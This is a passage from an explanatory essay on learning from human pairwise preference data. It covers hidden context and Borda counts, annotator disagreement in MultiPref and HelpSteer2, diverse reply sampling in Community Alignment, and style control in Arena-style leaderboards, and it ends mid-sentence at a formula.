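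Pairs of replies that give the same advice barely distinguish the two populations. The pooled share choosing the gentler reply would be 69% in the divided population and 73% in the uniform one, and a developer could infer anything from that gap only by trusting the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. The divided population doesn't fit a single Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that in such cases training finds the closest approximation the model allows.

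*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or goal. The paper describes a hypothetical assistant for college applicants whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

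A choice between two replies doesn't record how much better one is for the user. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20%, who have low incomes, gain 20 points. The average effect is a gain of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points. If the low-income users gained only 2 points each, the average would be a loss of 0.4 points. But if everyone picks the reply that is better for them, 80% of choices go against the grant in both cases.

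Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the order of replies by average benefit. Standard training instead recovers their order by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each reply by its average chance of beating the others. This result assumes that all pairs come up equally often and that the model can give each reply any score. The Borda ranking matches average benefit if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every reply, but that poorly describes a grant that only some students need. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), direct preference optimisation also follows the Borda count.

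Hidden context can at least be detected. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a mean score and a spread for each reply, then calculated how much of the total variation the means explained. On HH-RLHF, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that something is missing from the model's inputs, but not what it is. A low share for the replies about the father could come from disagreement about tone or about family.

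### Asking the same person twice

A 50–50 split on one pair of replies has at least three possible explanations. People might be choosing more or less at random, half might firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or everyone might find the replies equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a developer should average out random noise, personalise for firm differences, and ask further questions if people have no preference.

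Repeating the comparison with the same person helps. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answers. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. For the crossed pair, two random members of the divided population disagree 50% of the time, but one person contradicts themselves only 21% of the time ($2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12$). In the uniform population both figures are 50%. An option to say "no preference" would reveal the people who are indifferent.

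The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable taste. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it for consistency will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. Repeating the comparison also can't replace the crossed pair, because members of both populations pick the gentle family reply over the blunt career one 88% of the time on each occasion.

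Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose having people rank three replies instead of two. Each ranking then provides several comparisons from the same person, even if that person is anonymous.

### When differences between users help

Once a developer knows who made each choice, differences between users can make learning easier. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a model in which all users respond to the same features but give them different weights:

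$$R_i(x, y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x, y)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is user $i$'s weight on it. In the running example the features are $G$ and $F$, and each user's weights are $a$ and $b$, but Kang's learner has to infer the features from the choices.

If every user had $a = b$, the learner could mistake some of a reply's gentleness for family-first advice. The total score would stay the same, so nobody's choices would expose the error. A user who cares only about tone would expose it. Kang's user-diversity condition requires enough variation in users' weights to expose any error about the features that would change the best reply for someone. One way to guarantee this is to check that the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top$ over users, a square table of weights multiplied together, has full rank. The divided and uniform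 populations give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first has full rank and the second does not. The same division that misled the developer with anonymous data now helps the learner.

When the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps updating its best guess has a total loss that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case loss for a broad class of learners keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The theorem assumes a finite set of known users, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to several replies, and a best reply for each user that beats all others by some minimum margin. It also assumes that the learner samples from a reference model or stays reasonably close to it. Kang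 supports the theory with simulations, including one of ten invented users over 400,000 rounds, which is far more feedback than real people give.

The theorem also covers only replies that the reference model might produce. If that model wrote only gentle family replies and blunt career replies, the learner could pick the right one for every user without separating $a$ from $b$. Varied users therefore don't remove the need for varied replies.

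### Disagreement in two real datasets

The fullest evidence on why real annotators disagree comes from conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four of its 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five of its roughly 1,000 annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as a conflict if annotators preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, annotators conflicted on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

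They read 100 conflicts from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check whether they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

| Group | Cause of the conflict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
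| **Style** | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| **Style** | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| **Style** | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| **Style** | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals** | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals** | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals** | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals** | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
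| **Errors** | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a conflict can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than careless annotators, and the table supports this conclusion.

The study can't show how much of the disagreement is about values, because its list of causes has no category for them. A conflict between the gentle family reply and the blunt career reply would probably go under length, if it fitted anywhere. Some disagreements about values must be among the refusals, but how often refusals appear depends heavily on the prompts, as the zeros for HelpSteer2 suggest. The researchers also inferred the causes without asking the annotators. Where one reply was both longer and more permissive, they could not tell which difference had decided the choice, and a reward model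 has the same problem.

The researchers also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's choice. The table gives the average probability that these models assigned to the reply they scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

| Annotators' judgments | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, everyone | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, everyone |
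|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed on a preference** | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| **Mostly called it a tie** | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **Disagreed** | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| **Disagreed strongly** | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.80 can be reasonable for a single contested pair, since three out of four annotators may have preferred the same reply. But the models' scores were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Majority labels partly explain this, because they record a three-to-one vote the same way as a unanimous one. Training on every annotator's choice lowered the scores for both agreed and contested pairs, so it did little to help tell them apart.

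Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a mean and a spread for each reply, much like Siththaranjan and colleagues' model. Given one contested and one uncontested pair from MultiPref, it would identify the contested one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model trained on majority labels. It predicted individual preferences just as accurately as the standard model.

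They used a related model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' replies. For 21 of the top 50 prompts, some replies complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied. A developer who trusted those verdicts would be taking a side in a dispute over what an assistant should be willing to do.

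## How the replies on offer limit what can be learned

The crossed pair for the question about the ailing father requires a gentle reply that recommends keeping the job, but developers rarely write such replies. To get the candidate replies that a person compares, they usually run a language model several times on the same prompt. If the model recommends caring for the father every time, users who would put their career first can't show it. They will still pick a reply, perhaps the shortest, and the data will record a preference for short replies.

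*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of choices between them will show which users wanted a reply that draws on their faith.

### What people choose and what models write

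To find out how common this problem is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They mainly used two dimensions of values that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

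The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". For each prompt, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 wrote short replies from different perspectives, and the researchers selected and labelled three of them by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from these three replies and the model's default reply. The researchers scored a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1, and averaged each person's scores. They did the same for survival and self-expression, leaving out choices of the default reply.

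In all five countries, people's averages clustered around "balanced" but spread in every direction. On these prompts, the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries and much more of the difference between people in the same country.

The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models without mentioning values, and had GPT-4o judge where each reply stood relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores lay in the region the models covered.

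That 41% is rough because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three labelled replies would miss the exact middle by at least 0.15 on average, so chance must account for some of the spread between people. The evidence about what the models write is firmer because it doesn't depend on anybody's choices. When a model wrote four replies to the same prompt, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, averaged across models, and at least one favoured survival values in 30%.

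### Asking for variety

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, didn't reliably help, because a model can word the same secular advice in many ways. Collecting more replies would be slow. If each reply has an independent 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has a probability of $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%, of containing at least one. A developer would need about 22 replies to each prompt for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one.

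Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had one model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The models could already write traditional and survival replies, and this instruction, which doesn't name any particular value, raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

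The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They paired the opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset of value-laden conversations described earlier, with three sets of replies: ordinary replies from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and deliberately diverse replies from Llama 3.3. A judge model stood in for users and picked whichever reply was closer to one chosen value, such as tradition, regardless of length or tone. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, either by putting examples in the prompt or by one of three training methods. The judge then compared the steered models with the originals.

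With either set of ordinary replies, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance, but with the diverse replies they won roughly 70–90% of the time. So one model with the right instruction provided more useful variety than 21 models without it.

The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so the win rates measure how well the models learned the judge's idea of tradition, which may differ from a religious user's. But using one judge throughout meant only the replies varied. If even a perfectly consistent judge can't convey a value by choosing between ordinary replies, real people, who also care about other things, are unlikely to.

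The researchers used diverse sampling to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose from four replies, three deliberately diverse and one default. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

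### Measurable and expressed preferences

A developer who inherits a dataset needs to know how the replies in it differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the replies differ on a feature, and expressed if that feature also predicts which reply people choose. If both replies are always secular, a preference for religious advice isn't measurable, however strongly people hold it.

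Their method finds the features without a list drawn up in advance:

1. **Subtract the embeddings.** An embedding model turns each reply into 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. Subtracting one reply's numbers from the other's gives $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$, which captures how the replies differ but means nothing to a human reader.
2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each $e_\Delta$ from a few of 32 features. About four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value $z$ is positive if reply A has more of it and negative if reply B does.
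3. **Describe each feature.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if those judgments correlate with the feature's values.
4. **Compare the features with people's choices.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature $j$ relates to the chance that people choose reply A:

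$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. With $\ell_\Delta$ included, $\beta_j$ measures whether people favour the feature when the replies are equally long. The first three steps don't use anyone's choices, so a developer can check what a dataset can be used to measure before paying people to judge it.

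Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, where many participants explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features. But the regression controls only for length, so its estimate for one feature can still include the effect of another that tends to occur with it.

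### PRISM beside Community Alignment

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the replies they offered varied in different ways. PRISM's replies varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's replies varied in topic and values, but their style was fairly consistent. This is probably because PRISM drew its replies independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for replies that reflected diverse values.

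The third column of these selected results is the change in a reply's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, with length held constant. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare replies from different models.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PRISM** | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 points | 10% |
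| **PRISM** | States definite opinions | −8 points | 23% |
| **PRISM** | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| **Community Alignment** | Practical steps rather than advice about mindset | +17 points | 15% |
| **Community Alignment** | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 points | 10% |
| **Community Alignment** | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
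| **Chatbot Arena** | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

PRISM's participants disliked both replies that gave a definite opinion and replies that refused to give one. They seem to have wanted the assistant to discuss a controversy without taking sides, which is a view about what it should be permitted to do. PRISM can therefore reveal some disagreements about values, but it reveals much less about which side of a controversy a person supports, because the replies seldom took different sides.

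The sustainability result shows that asking for diverse values can produce irrelevant replies. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had little to do with the user's request. A user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit, for instance, was offered a lecture on renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Rejecting that reply is little evidence of the user's values. A developer could still misread such rejections as indifference to the environment, although three-quarters of participants placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A reward model could also learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even in answer to a question about cutting emissions.

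A better test would use prompts to which both values are relevant. The question about the ailing father is a good one, because a reply about duty and a reply about the user's career would both seem relevant.

### Personalising only the layout

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much people's preferences differ on each feature. They gave each person $a$ a separate weight $\beta_{j,a}$ on feature $j$ and assumed these weights follow a bell curve with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$, so a larger $\tau_j$ means people differ more on that feature.

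The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs rather than bulleted lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42. Most people preferred lists, but about 18% fall above zero on the bell curve, meaning that they preferred paragraphs. Three features, including the emphasis on sustainability, shared the next highest $\tau_j$ of 0.22, followed by spiritual or cultural reflections at 0.21. Opinions on those reflections varied with people's politics, and opinions on lists varied with age, gender and education.

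So layout divided people most even in a dataset built to bring out values, which is some evidence that tastes in layout vary widely. But the researchers put every feature on a common scale according to how much it varied in the data, which tends to give a lower $\tau_j$ to features on which replies seldom differ.

They then personalised the layout. First they fitted one shared set of weights to the half of the participants who had made the fewest choices. For each of the others, they used between one and 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on paragraphs and lists. Predictions of the person's remaining choices improved by up to 1.1% in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With only a few conversations, choosing those in which the layouts differed most gave larger gains than choosing at random.

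The gain is small, but the method lets a developer decide what the assistant may learn about a user. Someone who likes paragraphs can get them without the model also adjusting to their politics. A user's values can still affect the style they get, however. If the replies in paragraphs also tend to be the spiritual ones, a religious user's choices will raise the weight on paragraphs, because the model has no other personal weight to adjust. The user would then get paragraphs they never wanted, but the opinions in the replies wouldn't change.

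A broader attempt to personalise brought no reliable benefit on Community Alignment or PRISM. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's weights into a shared part and a personal adjustment for each user. On Community Alignment, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the typical user in the sample had supplied 225 comparisons.

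To check that the method could find personal differences, researchers altered PRISM's data so that two groups had opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can detect strong, clear-cut differences, though it may miss weaker ones. The result is consistent with the gain from personalising layout, and suggests that a developer who adjusts one well-chosen weight may learn something that is lost when a model has to infer which differences matter.

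### How often a trait gets the chance to matter

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of traits, such as "is more polite" or "is more concise". For each pair, a judge model picks the reply that shows more of the trait, or neither. The researchers then calculate

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one reply. Within those pairs, $\kappa$ measures how much the judge's picks agree with people's choices beyond chance. It is 1 if people always choose the reply with more of the trait, 0 if they do so half the time and −1 if they never do. Suppose the replies differ in politeness in 40% of pairs, and people choose the politer one in 70% of those. Then $\kappa$ is $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$, and the strength is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$.

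In a sample of conversations from Chatbot Arena, people most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). PRISM's participants also favoured longer, more confident and more accurate replies, but they preferred more polite and less casual language. Movva and colleagues found a similar contrast, with an informal tone favoured on Chatbot Arena and disfavoured in PRISM. This may be because people want a different tone for a chat about religion than for a joke. Pooling the two datasets would therefore mix opposite preferences about tone.

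A trait's strength is $\kappa$, which measures how much people care about the trait, multiplied by relevance, which is how often the replies differ in it. On Chatbot Arena, refusing to answer carries a 31-point penalty when the two replies differ on it, as the table above shows, but its strength is only −0.05, which makes it look minor beside formatting. The strength is this small because refusals separate the replies in only 16% of pairs, and $-0.31 \times 0.16$ is about −0.05. Similarly, a disagreement about religion that decided every choice it touched, but arose in only 5% of pairs, would have a strength of at most 0.05. Finding out what people care about therefore requires looking at relevance and $\kappa$ separately, not just ranking traits by strength.

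### Writing comparisons from survey answers

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from people's values and wrote replies to match. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept questions about what people ought to do, such as which qualities children should learn, and dropped those about habits and beliefs about the world. They sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

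For each person and each group of related questions, a language model uses that person's answers to write a realistic request, a reply the person should prefer and one they should reject. Someone who ranks family far above work might yield a request much like the one about the ailing father. A second step expands the replies to the usual length of an assistant's answer without changing their stance. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English so that differences between languages would not obscure differences in values.

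The researchers first checked whether the comparisons preserved the survey's information. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using their original answers, and 78.0% of the time using the comparisons written for them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The comparisons therefore kept most of the information about country, though some of the classifier's accuracy may come from local details that the models added rather than from values.

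Next they trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of the five countries. They compared each version's answers to everyday dilemmas with its country's scores in GLOBE, a study of culture based on a survey of managers. After training, the gap between the answers and the scores shrank by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. Overall, they picked the trained model's reply over the original model's with a probability of 0.66, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 0.57, which was not significant. The test used the 36 prompts on which the automatic scores differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. People were judging what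 was typical of their country, which may not be what they would want from an assistant.

A larger worry is that nobody who answered the survey saw the replies, so the method has to assume that people's general answers predict what they would want in a particular case. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. PLURAL's survey questions are more concrete, so they may predict better, but the result is still a reason to show respondents the synthetic replies before treating the labels as their preferences.

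Synthetic comparisons are also limited by what the survey covers. Ghate and colleagues, who also use World Values Survey questions to test reward models, note that the survey omits many culturally specific values, such as those in Indigenous world views. Using English throughout removes differences between languages, but the replies can still differ in style. A model that writes on behalf of a traditional person may also write more formally, which would make tone correlate with values again.

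Training can lose information as well. In PLURAL's experiments, the models for different countries were much more alike than the countries themselves, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. A simpler method, which trains models to imitate the preferred replies without using the rejected ones, kept 30%.

### The same people, a different disagreement

Judging by their own explanations, people seem to give values little weight when they choose a reply. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons that PRISM's participants gave in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share that mentioned values was 5.7% where the two replies' values were most alike, about 15% in the middle of the range and 10.4%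 where they were furthest apart. Yao and colleagues conclude that other qualities often decide the choice even when the replies express different values.

That may be right, but PRISM is poorly suited to testing it. Its ordinary model replies seldom differ much in values, so even the most different pairs may not have differed much. Participants also generally gave feedback on a whole conversation after it ended, and may not have been thinking about a particular pair of replies.

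Suppose one user always prefers gentler replies and advice that favours family, while another always prefers blunter replies and advice that favours a career. If they choose between replies in 95 pairs that differ only in tone and five that differ only in advice, they will disagree on all 100, and 95% of their disagreements will be about style. If 95 pairs instead differ only in advice and five only in tone, 95% of the same two users' disagreements will be about values.

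The same doubt applies to the earlier finding that annotators mostly disagreed about length, format and detail. Their values may conflict more often than this finding suggests, because people can't show that they disagree about a value when both replies share it. To learn which kind of disagreement is more common, a researcher should first count the pairs of replies that differ in values and the pairs that differ only in style, then compare how often people disagree within each group.

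## Separating style by statistics and by rewriting

A developer working with existing votes can't change the replies people saw, but can measure some features of those replies, such as their length, and estimate how much of the voting they account for. Someone planning a new study can do better by rewriting replies so that they differ in only one feature, then asking people to choose between them.

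### Style control

Style control means adding measured style features to a model of votes, to estimate what preferences remain after allowing for them. Arena (formerly called Chatbot Arena) introduced it in August 2024 for its ranking of models by visitors' votes, in which each Bradley–Terry score belongs to a model rather than to a single reply. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extend the usual equation with a term for style:

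$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their replies on feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature in the votes. One regression estimates all the strengths and weights together.

Arena measures length in tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and counts headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, it divides the difference between the replies by their total:

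$$\Delta_f = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Replies of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Rescaling each $\Delta_f$ by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that Arena published in 2024: 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If two models are equally strong, a reply that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time. The same difference in lists, headers or bold changes the chance of winning by less than a percentage point.

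A model's adjusted strength, $\beta$, predicts how it would do against a rival whose replies had the same length and formatting. When Arena first made this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. According to Huang and colleagues, the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

Arena doesn't treat the weights as universal. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the web search ranking went back to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena used the same method to correct for influences unrelated to style. In votes from one new source, people favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

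Adjusting for style can affect which model seems best. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then asked people to compare the results with NVIDIA's own version. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Without style control, NVIDIA's assistant scored 1,182 and the best of the agents' assistants scored 1,161, which means NVIDIA's would win about 53% of the time. With style control, they scored 1,095 and 1,094.

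### The French votes

The most detailed study of these adjustments, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 decisive votes on replies in French from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. It measured only the text people could see when they voted, and controlled for which model wrote each reply when estimating the weights. The table shows how much a reply's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

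| Feature | Entered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| **Headers** | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| **Lists** | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| **Emoji** | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| **Code blocks** | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. On those same votes, the estimate for bold was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the change of sample doesn't explain why it fell. The effects are modest, since an 11% rise in odds means the reply with more bold wins 52.6% of otherwise even contests.

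Vocabulary variety had a larger weight than bold in the full model. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the average share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, which is almost unrelated to a reply's length. An increase of one standard deviation went with 16.8% higher odds. The figure was 32.3% without controlling for which model wrote each reply, so much of the apparent preference for varied vocabulary was a preference for certain models. Even the lower figure may partly reflect differences in content, such as using specific terms where other replies repeat general ones.

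The weight on bold type also varied with the length of the conversation. It was 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange and 3.1% after several, while the weight on vocabulary variety barely changed. Perhaps people rely more on bold type when they have little else to judge by. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. GPT-5.3, which writes concisely, rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. On the live site in July 2026, switching on a simpler version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. People who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model might take this as proof that the adjustment works.

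For better evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. Each comparison covered between 10 and 38 models, and the main one did not include GPT-5.3. These results therefore provide no evidence that adjusted rankings measure capability better.

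Benchmarks are also a limited standard here. They can show whether a ranking favours models that get sums and code right, but the question about the ailing father has no answer key. A ranking could match every benchmark and still mix people's taste in tone with their views about family.

### What adjustment removes and what it leaves

Style control can remove quality along with style. Suppose voters care only about useful facts, each of which takes 50 words and adds 0.5 to a reply's log-odds of winning. Model A usually gives four facts in 200 words and model B two facts in 100, so A leads by 1.0 and wins about 73% of the time. An analyst who measures only length will find that each extra word is associated with a 0.01 rise in the log-odds. Adjusting for A's 100 extra words then removes its entire lead and ranks the models level, even though A gives twice as many useful facts.

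Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The results of Huang and colleagues include a likely example. After one of the AI agents retrained its assistant using people's votes, the assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, even with length controlled. Many of the 61-token answers were probably incomplete, though the retraining may also have improved them in other ways.

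Some features that analysts adjust for are part of the answer itself. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applied style control to votes on questions about images, and counted the named people, places and objects in a reply as a feature of style. That count had its largest weight, 0.25, for requests to identify what was in the picture. A user who asks who painted something wants a name, so adjusting for names takes away credit for answering the question. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for waiting time, which may partly reflect quality, because a model that reasons for longer often answers better.

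When features occur together, the way the regression divides credit between them is also unstable. In the French votes, headers and lists each lost about 60% of their weight when the other formatting features were added to the model. Huang and colleagues' estimated weight on length rose from 0.169 in one round of voting to 0.394 in the next, while their weight on lists fell from 0.294 to 0.222. Each estimate comes from about a thousand votes and is imprecise, but the changes show why a weight on lists can't be treated as a fact about human taste. Weights also vary by task. Chou and colleagues found a weight on length of 0.46 for captions and 0.20 for code, so a single weight for every task would correct captions too little and code too much.

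Anything the analyst didn't measure still affects the adjusted score. Arena's usual four features leave out tone, so in April 2025 Arena tested adding emoji and a model's rating of how positive each reply sounded. With these added, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so a single weight on positivity can't describe the preference. It may reverse depending on the request, as some visitors may have asked the models to make fun of them.

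An adjusted score therefore still mixes accuracy, advice and willingness to help with hedging, directness and any other feature of manner that nobody counted, so it doesn't measure substance, still less values. If users choose the gentle family reply over a blunt career reply of the same length and layout, style control doesn't change the result. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Arena does for text, images, documents and search, so readers can see how much depends on the adjustment. They also think only an experiment can settle whether presentation itself sways votes.

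### Rewriting a reply, twice

In a rewriting experiment, the researcher changes one feature of a reply, checks that the claims and advice are unchanged, and compares the two versions. Language models make the rewriting easy, but they usually change more than the researcher asked for. A model told to make a reply more cheerful may also fix its spelling or shorten it.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a correction for measuring what reward models respond to. They have a model rewrite each reply to add or remove a feature, then rewrite the result to reverse that change, and compare the two rewrites while ignoring the original. Let $R$ be the reward model's score, and let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be rewrites of reply $y$ with and without the feature. The estimated effect is

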